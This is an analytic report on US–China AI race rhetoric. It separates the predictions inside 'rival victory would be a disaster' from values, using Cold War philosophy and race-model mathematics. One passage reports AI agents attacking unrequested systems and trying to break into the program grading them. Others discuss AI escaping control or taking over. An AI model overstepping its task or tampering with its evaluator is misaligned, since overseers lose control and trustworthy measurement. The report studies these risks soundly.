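# Factual predictions inside the judgment that a rival state's AI victory would be a disaster

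## What people fear when they fear a rival state winning at AI

The United States and China are the two leading developers of artificial intelligence, and both governments treat it as a source of economic and military power. Many officials, executives and researchers, most of them American, believe it would be a disaster if the other country won the competition to develop it. Some consider that outcome as bad as humanity losing control of AI altogether. People appeal to this belief when they argue about chip exports, safety rules and whether a country can risk slowing down. The belief rests partly on values about what sort of government people ought to live under. It also rests on predictions about what the winning state and its AI systems would do, which could be wrong even if the values are right.

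In this report, the home state is the one whose perspective a person takes when judging an AI victory, and the rival state is the one whose victory that person fears. In most writing on the subject, the United States is the home state and China is the rival, though a writer in Beijing would reverse the roles.

### The judgment in 2026

In September 2026 Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, told an audience in Washington that there would be no day after tomorrow if China won the AI race. He said America's other strategic strengths would become irrelevant, and even its defense budget would no longer be enough to protect it (EFE, *Estados Unidos*, CNN Chile, 2026). In June he had already called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*, 2026).

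Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, took Bessent's side the same month. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) mainly argues that AI companies must slow down, because AI has begun to speed up its own development and the methods for controlling it have not kept pace. But he writes that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead of China, since a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger for the United States and the world". He predicts that projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party will run the same risks that American companies are working to prevent, and that even if they avoid those risks, they will be able to "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones. Stefan Bauschard, who writes a newsletter on education and AI, quotes this passage in *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026). He agrees that the United States cannot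 simply stop while China continues, but finds the rest "more asserted than demonstrated".

Anthropic had made the case at greater length in *2028* (May 2026), which describes two possible worlds two years ahead, one in which America and its allies hold a commanding lead and one in which China has nearly caught up. The paper ranks a Chinese lead among the greatest threats to a successful transition to powerful AI.

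These fears predate 2026. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, devoted a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness* (June 2024) to the subject, titled "The free world must prevail". In written testimony to a House committee, Beall (2025) warned of an "existential crisis" if any nation, and particularly a hostile one, built superintelligence under present conditions. Superintelligence here means AI that far exceeds the abilities of the most capable people. On this account, a rival's hostility adds to the danger by an unstated amount, and most of the danger might exist whoever builds superintelligence.

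### Four terms

Amodei's case against a Chinese lead in AI considers both the possibility that China's AI goes wrong and the possibility that it works. Researchers have terms for what could happen in each case.

An AI system is aligned if it acts as its developers or controllers intend, whether or not their intentions are good. A surveillance system that did exactly what a secret police force wanted would be perfectly aligned.

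Loss of control is an outcome in which AI systems pursue their own goals and no state can correct them. Amodei cites a 2026 incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face as a small step in that direction. A swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to break into the program that was grading their performance. The damage was minimal, but Amodei worries that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm, no better aligned, could take over much of the internet. The incident happened at an American company, so the danger is not specific to the rival state.

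A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all other states. The usual route to it in the literature is an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI so quickly that a short head start becomes an enormous one. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) write that a state with such an advantage could replace anarchy, the international relations term for a world without a ruler, with hierarchy. They add that a superintelligence that escaped human control might take the top place itself.

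The last fear is entrenchment, in which a regime becomes so secure that no foreseeable event would remove or reform it. Anthropic fears this because it thinks authoritarian rulers have always needed people to watch and repress the population for them, and that powerful AI may remove that need.

These ideas describe more than one disaster. If AI escapes everyone's control, no state has won, and it hardly matters whose laboratory it escaped from. If a rival regime dominates the world and entrenches itself, its AI must have obeyed it fairly well. Saying that the rival's victory would be as bad as loss of control therefore means comparing two different futures. Formal models of AI races reduce that comparison to a single number, called enmity.

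### What "winning" means

In September 2025 Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, said the United States needed a "metric for winning" its race with China. According to Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025), American leaders in government and business agreed the country must win but disagreed about nearly everything else. Such a metric is hard to supply partly because people use "winning" to mean at least three things.

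Winning can mean having the best model. This kind of lead is the easiest to measure, since researchers can run the same tests on everyone's systems, and the least stable, since the next release may end it.

Winning can also mean gaining the most wealth or military strength from AI, regardless of who built the best model. Bauschard imagines an American system that solves the hardest mathematical problem while Chinese systems run in more factories, vehicles and hospitals. It is not obvious which country would be ahead. Anthropic divides the competition into four fronts: the capability of the models, their adoption at home, their distribution abroad, and each country's political stability through the economic upheaval. It considers capability the most important but grants that a country with slightly weaker models could come out ahead by adopting them faster.

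Winning can also mean dominance, or holding a decisive strategic advantage. Bessent's remarks make sense only on this reading, because a country that merely had the second-best model or a smaller share of the profits would still have a future, and its defense spending would still be of some use. Donald Trump's line that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which Rendall and colleagues quote, seems to conflate all three meanings.

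An argument goes wrong when it starts with one meaning of "winning" and ends with another. Evidence that Chinese laboratories are catching up is about models, but the feared disaster is usually Chinese dominance, and analysts disagree about whether a lead in models would bring dominance. Anthropic is more careful here than most. It rejects the idea of a race with a finish line and describes a continuing contest for advantage. In its bad scenario, Chinese systems are still a few months behind, but China has deployed them more widely in its economy and armed forces, used them to break into critical infrastructure abroad, and sold cheap, adequate AI to much of the world.

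Bauschard proposes looking for a specific difference in capability that changes what one side can do to the other, instead of asking who leads. For example, China would have a serious advantage, whatever the rankings showed, if it could launch cyberattacks on American weapons that American systems could not detect or recover from. This proposal seems right, and it would help readers check many public claims that a rival's AI victory would be a disaster.

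### Where the two countries stand

The United States has a modest lead in AI models. Bessent said in April 2026 that it was three to six months ahead, the Miami Herald reported, and Anthropic's estimate in May was at least several months. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* describes a clear American lead across tests of mathematics, coding and long tasks. The Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* reports a narrower estimate, that the top American model was only 2.7 percent ahead of its Chinese counterpart. These estimates don't really conflict, because a few months of progress can show up as a small difference in score. Chinese laboratories often release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, though Anthropic observes that they now seem to be withholding their best ones.

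The gap in computing power is much wider. Anthropic cites an analysis of the companies' production plans which estimates that the Chinese chipmaker Huawei would make 4 percent as much computing power as its American competitor Nvidia in 2026, and 2 percent in 2027. It also cites a study which estimates that America would have roughly 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector if Washington tightened its restrictions on Chinese access to American chips. Brookings also points to a gap in spending, comparing Alibaba's plan to invest over $53 billion in three years with the roughly $80 billion that Microsoft alone spent in 2025.

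Anthropic attributes the small gap in models partly to the talent of Chinese researchers, but mostly to smuggled chips, rented access to data centers outside China, and distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one). Anthropic has a stake in the matter because it competes with Chinese open-weight models, as Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University has pointed out, and the policies it recommends would hold those competitors back. Its figures on chips may still be sound.

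### Whether China is racing at all

There is some doubt about whether China is racing to build the most advanced AI. Raja Krishnamoorthi, then the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with the Chinese Communist Party, told a hearing that China was "making an all-out push to dominate AGI", according to Fox Business' *Lawmakers grapple with questions of safety vs speed in AI race*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that performs most intellectual tasks at least as well as the most competent people, and many researchers expect superintelligence to follow soon after. Rendall and colleagues, however, concluded in October 2026 that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence".

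Much of the evidence people cite in this dispute fits either view. Anthropic notes that Beijing has put tens of billions of dollars into AI and semiconductors and that the Party is highly motivated to make China the leading AI power. This shows that the government wants to be strong in AI, but not that it is aiming for superintelligence. The government programs that Anthropic itself describes prioritize robots and spreading AI through the economy and the state. Chinese laboratories do pursue the frontier, but the government doesn't necessarily share their ambitions.

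The American side of the race is easier to document. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a Manhattan Project-style program to acquire AGI. The technology analyst Paul Triolo argues in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* that American policy came to be based on the fear that China, if it reached AGI first, would use it to gain "unspecified advantages". If Triolo and Rendall's group are right, the United States may be racing against a competitor with a different goal. It may also be giving China a reason to join the race, which is why Rendall and colleagues urge Washington to avoid provoking one.

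### The same fear in China

China's commerce ministry responded to Amodei's essay within two days, calling it "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI", as Stan reported in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026). The technology commentator Xiang Ligang complained that Amodei wanted China's cooperation in pacing AI while openly seeking to widen the American lead. These official and semi-official replies, carried by a state newspaper, contain more accusation than forecast. Still, the ministry is accusing the United States of seeking dominance, the same aim that Bessent attributes to China.

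A Chinese reader could easily find support for fearing an American victory in Anthropic's good scenario. In it, the American lead is "commanding and expanding", Chinese companies have lost nearly all their customers outside a small group of autocracies, and Washington has gained leverage over Beijing on trade and strategic questions. Anthropic presents this as security for democracies, but to a Chinese reader it describes the rival state winning. Anthropic also quotes a Chinese cybersecurity analyst on Claude Mythos Preview, an American model released to selected partners in April 2026 that is very good at finding flaws in software. The analyst compared China to someone still sharpening swords while the other side mounts an automatic Gatling gun.

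The two governments are talking despite their mutual fear. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said before a November 2026 meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping that he expected the countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and that they had agreed on a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents. Bessent, who expects disaster if China wins, therefore also treats some dangers of AI as common to both countries.

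### Five predictions

The judgment that a rival state's AI victory would be a disaster usually contains five predictions, whichever country is the rival. Each has a matching prediction about the home state.

1. The rival's AI would either obey its rulers well enough to serve their purposes or escape human control more readily than the home state's AI would.
2. Winning would give the rival enough power to dominate other countries, the home state among them.
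3. The winning regime would keep or tighten its hold on the people under it, and AI would help to make that hold permanent.
4. The winner would keep most of the wealth and other benefits of AI for itself and not share them widely.
5. The rival's values would remain different from the home state's even if people on both sides were well informed and thought long and carefully about them.

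## How one judgment mixes predictions with values

Two people can disagree about whether the rival's victory would be a disaster because they expect different events, or because they care about different things even though both accept all five predictions. These disagreements can be equally sharp and sound much alike, but evidence can help resolve only the first kind.

### Belief and attitude

The American philosopher Charles Stevenson built his account of moral argument on this difference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson*, his *Ethics and Language* (1944) separated disagreement in belief, where people hold beliefs that cannot all be true, from disagreement in attitude, where they want things that cannot all happen. In one of his examples, a boy named John wants to play football, but his mother doesn't want him to because it is dangerous. John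 agrees that it is dangerous and wants to play anyway, so more injury statistics are unlikely to settle their disagreement.

Most disputes involve disagreement in both attitude and belief. Stevenson imagined a union that wants higher wages and a company that opposes them. They disagree in attitude, but they may also disagree about how far the cost of living has risen, or how much the company could pay and still make a profit. An accountant could answer the question about profits, and the answer might change one side's attitude. If it didn't, the dispute would go on. Stevenson thought a moral dispute lasts until the attitudes agree, whether or not the facts are settled.

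Attitudes often rest on beliefs. According to Oxford University Press's summary of Stevenson's essay "The Nature of Ethical Disagreement", people's attitudes also determine which beliefs matter to a dispute. A union, for example, brings up the cost of living because it cares about hardship among workers. In the same way, someone who cares most about national independence will want to know whether winning at AI brings dominance, and someone who cares most about poverty will ask who gets the money.

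Stevenson also distinguished disagreement in attitude from disagreement about attitudes, which is a kind of disagreement in belief. If one American says that China's leaders want to dominate the world and another says that they mainly want security at home, the two Americans disagree about what those leaders want, which is a question of fact. Claims about "Chinese values" or "American values" are often factual in the same way. A historian or a pollster could show them to be false, even though they sound like moral claims.

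Stevenson drew the stronger conclusion that moral judgments consist at least partly of attitudes. Many philosophers reject this, but they can still use his distinction. A philosopher who believes in moral facts can separate what the company earns from what it owes its workers. Factual claims concern what is, was or would be the case, so people with different values could in principle agree on them. Evaluative claims concern how good or bad a described outcome is.

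### Words that describe and condemn

Sorting claims this way can be hard because people often use the same word to describe something and to judge it. In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), the British philosopher Bernard Williams called the concepts behind such words thick concepts, and his examples include treachery, brutality and courage. Calling an act brutal both describes it and condemns it. Thin terms such as "good" and "wrong" express a judgment but describe very little about the act.

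"Totalitarian" is a thick term, meaning that it both describes and evaluates. It describes a state that permits no organized opposition and tries to control the press, the economy and private associations, and it usually expresses disapproval. The argument that a totalitarian state must not win at AI depends on more than this disapproval. It also depends on the prediction that the state would still be totalitarian after it won, and perhaps on the prediction that it would govern other countries in the same way. A listener who hates totalitarianism will probably agree with the argument at once, and people tend not to question the predictions because anyone who does seems to be defending totalitarianism.

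"Free world" does the same thing with praise. Aschenbrenner's chapter title, "The free world must prevail", takes for granted that the countries he has in mind would still be free after prevailing. In *Has Man a Future?*, the British philosopher Bertrand Russell (1961) treated the phrase as a description and checked whether it was accurate. He wrote that Spain under Franco had nearly as little liberty as the Soviet Union under Khrushchev, yet the West befriended Spain. Britain was going out of its way to be friendly to Portugal while Portugal brutally suppressed the non-white population of Angola. The United States had made Communist Party membership a crime in most cases. Russell valued liberty as much as the people who used the phrase, but he questioned how much of it there was in the "free world".

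"Disaster" is a thinner term, since it conveys little about what would happen except that it would be very bad. Because it still suggests ruin on a large scale, someone who hears that a Chinese victory would be a disaster may think they have heard a forecast, when they have learned only that a forecast exists and not what it is.

### Whether the two can be separated

In *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy* (2002), the American philosopher Hilary Putnam denied that thick terms such as "cruel" can be split into a neutral description and a separate verdict. He argued that no list of neutral features picks out all cruel acts and no others, and that a person who couldn't see what was bad about cruelty would not know how to apply the word to a new case. He added that scientists rely on values too, because they prefer simple, coherent theories.

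Whether a government has "loosened its rule" depends on which liberties one counts, so a prediction that it will do so is not purely factual. A government might let people travel, trade and marry as they like while jailing more of its critics, and two honest observers could disagree about whether its rule had loosened or tightened.

To separate the predictions from the values in one judgment, two people who disagree need only describe some future event in terms both accept, so that both would recognize it if it happened. They don't need a neutral vocabulary for all of human life. They might ask whether the country will hold a national election within twenty years that the ruling party could lose, or whether its courts will free people whom the police hold without charge. Their values led them to choose these questions but don't determine the answers. Putnam would probably not have objected,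 because he attacked the idea of an absolute gulf between facts and values but allowed that distinguishing them is useful for some purposes.

The local separation has limits. If someone fears that people under the rival's rule would lose their dignity, questions about elections and courts cover only part of what that person means. The rest remains a mix of prediction and value, and it is better to describe it that way than to count it as one or the other.

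### A test for hidden predictions

To check whether a claim is a prediction, one can try to state it without praise or blame. The judgment depends on the claim if supposing it false, with everything else kept the same, changes the ranking of outcomes. In that case, evidence about the prediction matters. Otherwise, the person holds the judgment for other reasons.

The test is most useful on claims that sound like values, such as the common claim about the rival state that "their values would be built into the AI". *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, a post on the LessWrong forum by someone who is neither American nor Chinese, asks what it would mean to align an AI with "Democracy", "Confucianism" or the American Constitution. (CCP stands for the Chinese Communist Party and USG for the United States government.) The question is fair, because "their values" could mean the official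 ideology, the wishes of a few leaders, the habits of the engineers or the opinions of a billion people, and these may have little in common.

Stated neutrally, the claim contains several predictions. One is that the AI would refuse to criticize the ruling party. Another is that it would carry out the leaders' orders even against the people it was supposed to serve. A third is that it might keep pursuing its original goals after the leaders had changed their minds or died. An AI could do any one of these things without the others. For example, a chatbot that avoids certain historical subjects is a nuisance, and perhaps a serious one, but it can't use force against people as an army can.

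If all the claims about doctrine are false, and the rival's AI has no political opinions and does what its owner tells it, someone who feared worldwide propaganda should be less worried. But someone who feared that the rival's government would command an unbeatable military should be just as worried, because an AI without opinions would still serve that purpose. That person's concern was always power, and talk of the AI's values obscured it. If no one can reliably make an AI pursue chosen goals, then nobody's values would be built in, whichever country won.

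One reply to the LessWrong post offers a mechanism, arguing that Americans have written a great deal about rights, consent and fair government, and that American models learn from this writing by default. This claim can at least be investigated, but it is weaker than it looks because a Chinese company can train a model on the same writing, and a company in either country can train a model to ignore it.

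The test can mislead when a person has two sufficient reasons for the same judgment. Suppose someone thinks the rival would dominate other countries and also that its AI would escape control, and regards either as a disaster. If they suppose only one prediction is false, their judgment stays the same, and they may conclude that the prediction didn't matter. To find out whether the predictions matter, they have to suppose both are false. People are also not very good at reporting what they would think in circumstances they find hard to imagine, so their answers are evidence of their reasons but not proof.

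### Worse than what?

To call a rival's victory a disaster is to say that it would be much worse than some alternative. People often don't name the alternative, but it is usually a victory by the home state or a world in which nobody races. The matching predictions about the home state and predictions about a world without a race therefore matter as much as the five about the rival. Russell made the underlying point about the Cold War when he wrote that the East's crimes did not prove the West innocent.

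Which predictions matter can depend on which outcomes are compared. If AI built in a race would be equally likely to escape control whether American or Chinese companies built it first, that danger is no reason to prefer an American victory to a Chinese one, but it still gives everyone a reason to prefer no race. Someone who compares only the two victories may therefore overlook the danger.

Mateusz, who wrote an analysis of the AI race at the research group Convergence Analysis, found four claims that people tend to run together:

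- Some achievable AI technology would give one of today's superpowers a decisive strategic advantage.
- It would be good for the United States to get that advantage first, other things being equal.
- The United States can get it soon enough to justify the cost.
- Trying to get it is America's best way to make its values prevail, even if other countries respond by racing too.

Only the claim that American dominance would be good is mainly a value judgment, and even that depends on predictions about how Americans would use that dominance. The last claim is the one that recommends racing, and Mateusz points out that it compares racing with America's other options. The claim could be false even if America finished ahead of China, because a race can leave both countries worse off than they would have been without one.

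The realistic choice may be narrower still. Another reply to the LessWrong post argues that people almost never get to choose between AGI in America and AGI in China. They are more likely to decide something like whether China gets it three to six months after America or six to twelve. If that is right, even a person who is certain that a Chinese victory would be a disaster has to judge how much worse a three-month gap would be than a nine-month one.

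### Hook and Russell in 1958

A Cold War debate provides a clear example of the same mixture. In 1958 Russell and the American philosopher Sidney Hook argued in *The New Leader*, an American magazine, about whether communist rule would be worse than nuclear war. Hook opened in April with "Foreign Policy for Survival", and the exchange ended in July with Russell's "Freedom to Survive" and Hook's "Bertrand Russell Retreats". BRACERS's *Record Detail for 6733* (2004), part of a catalogue of Russell's correspondence, lists all three articles. In a later note Russell described the question as whether "the extermination of mankind would be better or worse than a communist victory" (BRACERS 2004).

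Others reduced it to two slogans, "better dead than red" and "better red than dead". Neither fits the men very well. Russell disliked Soviet rule. A Harvard Crimson profile from the early 1960s quotes him at the time of the Korean War as preferring American capitalism to Russian communism "without a moment's hesitation". He had supported the war against Hitler, so he was not a pacifist on principle. In March 1958, according to a letter in BRACERS, he wanted Britain to give up its nuclear weapons alone, but the United States and the Soviet Union to give theirs up by agreement. Both men thought communist rule would be bad, and they disagreed about much else.

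Russell and Hook disagreed first about whether communist tyranny would last. Russell argued in *Has Man a Future?* that even if communism were as bad as its worst enemies believed, later generations could improve it, because the dreadful tyrannies of the past had all been reformed or swept away in time. He made the same argument about anti-communism for readers who hated that more. In *The Autobiography of Bertrand Russell*, he recalls giving Hook the example of Genghis Khan, whom he considered horrible, and Kublai Khan, who reigned only a generation later and whom he considered admirable. He admits that Hook could have found plenty of counterexamples.

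Hook (1962) had a reason to think the old pattern would not continue. In "The Cold War and the West", a magazine symposium, he argued that a communist government with a monopoly of nuclear weapons could order any community to hand over its resistance fighters or be destroyed. People who had favored surrender to avoid nuclear war would then have the same reason to give up the resistance, and nobody would be left to overthrow the tyranny. This is a prediction about how a new technology affects political change, and it has the same form as Anthropic's argument that AI could let rulers repress without needing people to do it for them. The communist governments of Eastern Europe did fall between 1989 and 1991, but none of them had the nuclear monopoly Hook imagined.

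They also disagreed about what the war would do. Russell's comparison assumed that it might leave a "world of corpses". Hook called it the "sheerest dogmatism" to predict the end of all life, because the result would depend partly on what people did. Russell's second prediction would hold even if Hook was right about that. He predicted that even a nuclear war that went as well as possible would leave behind tight despotisms that rationed every necessity, so nobody could protect liberty by fighting one. If Russell was right, even a person who cared only about freedom would have no reason to want the war.

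Hook, however, argued in *The Cold War and the West* (1962) that there would be no war if the West was prepared to defend itself with nuclear weapons. He wrote that the communists believed they could win without fighting and doubted the loyalty of their own people, so they would attack only if sure of an easy victory. He also denied that surrender would make the West safe, since the Soviet Union and communist China might later fight each other, which could leave the West "both Red and Dead". Hook called it absurd to suppose that war and surrender were the only choices, since the balance of terror was already a third and controlled disarmament might follow it. Another contributor to *The Cold War and the West* rejected both slogans for much the same reason, and thought it pointless to make the terrible choice in advance while there were still ways to avoid it.

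Once these predictions are set aside, fairly few values remain. Hook refused to treat survival on any terms as the highest good. He asked what those who died fighting Hitler would say to people who now found tyranny tolerable to live under. Russell cared about everyone who might live later, and thought that a chance of a better world in some distant generation outweighed a great deal of present misery. He conceded that abstract argument could hardly refute the view that having no world at all is better than having a communist one. But he doubted that people who held this view had any right to impose it on those who did not by killing them, especially in neutral countries such as India, whose people had no part in the quarrel. This value is separate from the ranking itself, because someone may prefer death to communism for himself and still think he has no right to choose it for others.

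Hook applied a version of the supposition test to opponents who said that a communist victory had become the lesser evil now that the genial Khrushchev had replaced Stalin. He asked whether they would fight if Stalin were still alive, and answered that they obviously would not, because they thought a nuclear war worse than anything. If so, their argument did not depend on Khrushchev's character. This is a good objection to anyone who is certain that war would kill everybody. But someone who thought war would kill many people, though not all, could consistently fight Stalin and give in to Khrushchev.

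The same test weakens Russell's case more. If communist rule would certainly last forever and never improve, his argument from future generations fails, leaving only his argument from the rights of those who never agreed to die. In his autobiography he accepts that the examples from history settled nothing and that he was relying on hope, which he admits was not a logical argument. Russell reports that Hook found the prospect of Russian rule so dreadful that he would rather the human race ceased to exist. But in 1962 Hook defended standing firm largely by predicting that it would prevent the war. A reader who accepted that prediction could adopt Hook's policy and still agree with Russell that extinction was the worst outcome.

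Russell's record shows that a policy can change greatly while the values behind it stay the same. In the 1940s, when only America had the bomb, he thought it would be worthwhile to press Russia, even with a threat of war, to accept international control of atomic weapons. By 1959, after Russia had built its own bomb, he opposed such threats. In a passage that The Harvard Crimson quotes, he wrote that his aim had always been to prevent a war in which both sides could bring about a worldwide disaster.

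## Putting the judgment into numbers

Russell and Hook could argue about whether a communist victory would be worse than the end of mankind without saying by how much. A government deciding how much danger to run to win at AI needs at least a rough estimate of how much worse a rival's victory would be, because a risk worth taking to avoid a terrible outcome may be far too great to take to avoid a fairly bad one. Race models use a number called enmity for this. It measures how much worse a rival's successful AI is than one's own, on a scale where 1 means as bad as catastrophe, defined here as human extinction or humanity's permanent disempowerment through loss of control.

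### The race model

The idea comes from *Racing to the Precipice*, a short technical report by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) that models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team draws a random capability between 0 and a maximum μ, then chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. Only the winner's safety level affects the outcome, with the AI working with probability s and causing a disaster with probability 1 − s.

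Every team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care which team succeeds, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The maximum capability, μ, determines how much skill counts compared with recklessness. If μ is 0.5, a team that drops all its precautions gains one point, which is twice the largest possible gap in capability between two teams.

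In the simplest version, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the real situation in 2013, when organizations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. Since all the teams are in the same position, they all choose the same s, at the level where no team would gain by changing its own choice (a Nash equilibrium).

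Suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Each extra win replaces a rival's AI, worth s(1 − e) on average, with its own, worth s, so the team gains se each time. The total benefit is εse/μ. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in those cases its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster, by ε. That costs it ε/n. At the equilibrium the benefit and the cost are equal:

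se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en)

The probability of disaster is therefore 1 − μ/(en) if μ is smaller than en. If μ is larger, no team gains by cutting corners, so every team takes full precautions.

With two teams and μ at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 75 percent at an enmity of 1, 50 percent at 0.5, and zero at 0.25. The formula uses only the product of enmity and the number of teams, so four teams that dislike each other moderately (e = 0.5) are as dangerous as two that regard each other's success as a catastrophe (e = 1).

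The zero is less reassuring than it looks, because it depends on everyone's ignorance. Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. For two teams with μ at 0.5, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
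| 1 | 75% | 83% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 0.25 | 0% | 73% | 42% |

A team that knows it is weak takes risks, since it has little chance of winning otherwise. When capabilities are public, the leader also takes risks if the second team is close behind. Lower enmity still helps in every column, though much less when each team knows only its own strength. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries, merging projects or agreeing on common aims.

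### What the number leaves out

A team's enmity, e, describes its attitude to a world in which the rival's AI has worked. Amodei fears both that a Chinese lead would result in Chinese domination and that Chinese projects would lose control of their AI, but only the first fear belongs in e. The model already includes the second danger as the chance of disaster, so raising e because the rival is careless counts it twice.

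Armstrong and colleagues also choose the value of e at the start and work out what follows. This is reasonable for their purpose, but it means the model can't be used to explain why a team's enmity is 0.9 and not 0.3. A team might expect the rival to rule brutally forever, or it might expect fairly mild rule and mind it a great deal. Both could give the same value of e, and the model would then predict the same race.

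Armstrong and colleagues mention enmities above 1, where a team would prefer a disaster to its rival's victory, but leave them aside. Hook's view of Russian rule, as Russell reported it, would count as an enmity above 1.

### Three people and one formula

To see what is inside enmity, one can write the value of a rival's victory as a formula. Let d be the chance that the rival loses control of its AI, and q the chance that its regime liberalizes after winning. Let L be the value of the outcome if it does liberalize and E the value if it entrenches itself instead. A catastrophe is still worth 0, and a victory by the home state with its AI under control is worth 1. The rival's victory is then worth

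(1 − d) × [qL + (1 − q)E]

The part in square brackets is the value of a rival's win if its AI works, so it equals 1 − e. The two probabilities, d and q, are predictions, and L and E are evaluations.

In an example with invented figures, three people agree that d is 0.2 and L is 0.9. Person A thinks the regime has a 10 percent chance of liberalizing and values entrenched rule at 0.2. For A, the rival's victory is worth 0.8 × (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2), or 0.216. Person B shares A's values but gives liberalization a 60 percent chance. Person C shares A's predictions but values entrenched rule at 0.6.

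The formula also shows how much danger each of them should accept to win. If the home state's victory carries a risk r of catastrophe and is otherwise worth 1, it is worth 1 − r on average. Winning is better as long as 1 − r exceeds the value of the rival's victory, so the largest acceptable risk is 1 minus that value.

| Person | Chance of liberalizing (q) | Value of entrenched rule (E) | Value of the rival's victory | Enmity | Largest acceptable risk |
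|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.216 | 0.73 | 78% |
| B | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.496 | 0.38 | 50% |
| C | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.504 | 0.37 | 50% |

B and C would vote the same way on almost any policy, and they would give a pollster the same answer about how bad a rival's victory would be. But suppose a historian convinced everyone that regimes of this kind hardly ever liberalize, so that q was 0.1. B would now agree with A and accept a 78 percent risk. C, who already believed this, wouldn't move. If the historian instead convinced everyone that q was 0.6, A would drop to B's 50 percent and C would drop to 38 percent. To move C toward A's view, someone would have to argue that life under an entrenched regime is worse than C thinks. Some of that argument could be factual, for instance about what the police do to people, but part of it would be about how much freedom is worth.

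Evidence about whether the rival can control its AI would affect all three in the same direction. If d were 0.4 instead of 0.2, their limits would rise to 84, 63 and 62 percent. But if d rose because AI turned out to be hard for everyone to control, the home state's own risk would rise too and might then exceed the limit.

Person A's 78 percent may seem absurd. Rendall and colleagues think officials in a future race could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if lagging behind a rival seemed unacceptable, but 78 percent is far more than most people would defend in public. If A hesitates to accept that risk, then A either doesn't really value entrenched rule as low as 0.2 or doesn't believe the prediction. The calculation is therefore a useful check on strong language. Someone who calls a rival's victory nearly as bad as extinction, but would refuse a 40 percent risk of extinction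 to prevent it, has probably overstated the case.

The stronger claim, that a rival's victory would be exactly as bad as losing control, requires the victory to have a value of zero even if the rival's AI works. With a 10 percent chance of a liberalized future worth 0.9, the value is zero only if entrenched rule is worth −0.1, which makes it worse than extinction. Anyone who doesn't believe entrenched rule is that bad has to say that the regime has no chance of liberalizing, or that even a liberalized future under the former rival would be worthless.

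The formula is still too simple because it leaves out the possibility that the rival's victory wouldn't decide how everyone lives. Suppose A gives dominance only a 50 percent chance, and values a future in which the rival has won but can't dominate anyone at 0.8. The rival's victory is then worth 0.8 × (0.5 × 0.27 + 0.5 × 0.8), or 0.428, and A's limit falls from 78 to 57 percent even though A's values haven't changed. L and E likewise depend on unstated predictions about whether the winner would share its wealth and whether people's values would converge.

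It also treats the home state's victory as perfect. A person might instead think that after winning, the home state has an 80 percent chance of staying free and a 20 percent chance of a few people using AI to seize power there, an outcome the person values at 0.3. The home state's victory with its AI under control is then worth 0.86 instead of 1. The limits fall to 75 percent for A, 42 for B and 41 for C. The limit changes most for the people who fear the rival least, because they already valued the two victories fairly similarly.

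### Enmity between states

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) replaced the teams with states. It kept the payoffs of the 2013 model but added luck, so the state with the higher score doesn't always win. The original result is the extreme case, where even the smallest lead decides the race. When luck matters more, a state gains less by skimping on safety, and the race is usually safer.

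Emery-Xu and colleagues also explain that enmity can be high because two states are already bitter rivals. They presume that the United States would have taken fewer risks with the atomic bomb if it had been racing Britain instead of Germany. Enmity can also be high because the technology gives its owner so much power that losing the race is dangerous. Even bitter rivals are unlikely to risk a disaster over the next fighter jet. The first source of enmity mixes values with predictions about how the rival would behave, while the second is mostly a prediction about the technology. A state's enmity could therefore fall if it learned that AI brings less military power than it feared, even if its opinion of its rival didn't improve.

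An extension of the model lets states differ in how much they mind a disaster. The paper suggests that democracies would mind more, because research on war finds that they take more care to avoid casualties. If that is right, a democracy takes fewer precautions when racing an autocracy than when racing another democracy, in response to its rival's corner-cutting. The claim that democracies would mind more is an assumption carried over from war to technology, not a finding about AI, and it could be wrong for either country.

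Hostility also affects who takes the risks. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, a state that is behind waits until it has caught up before using a dangerous technology if the two sides are only moderately hostile. If they are very hostile and the state is not too far behind, it uses the technology at once.

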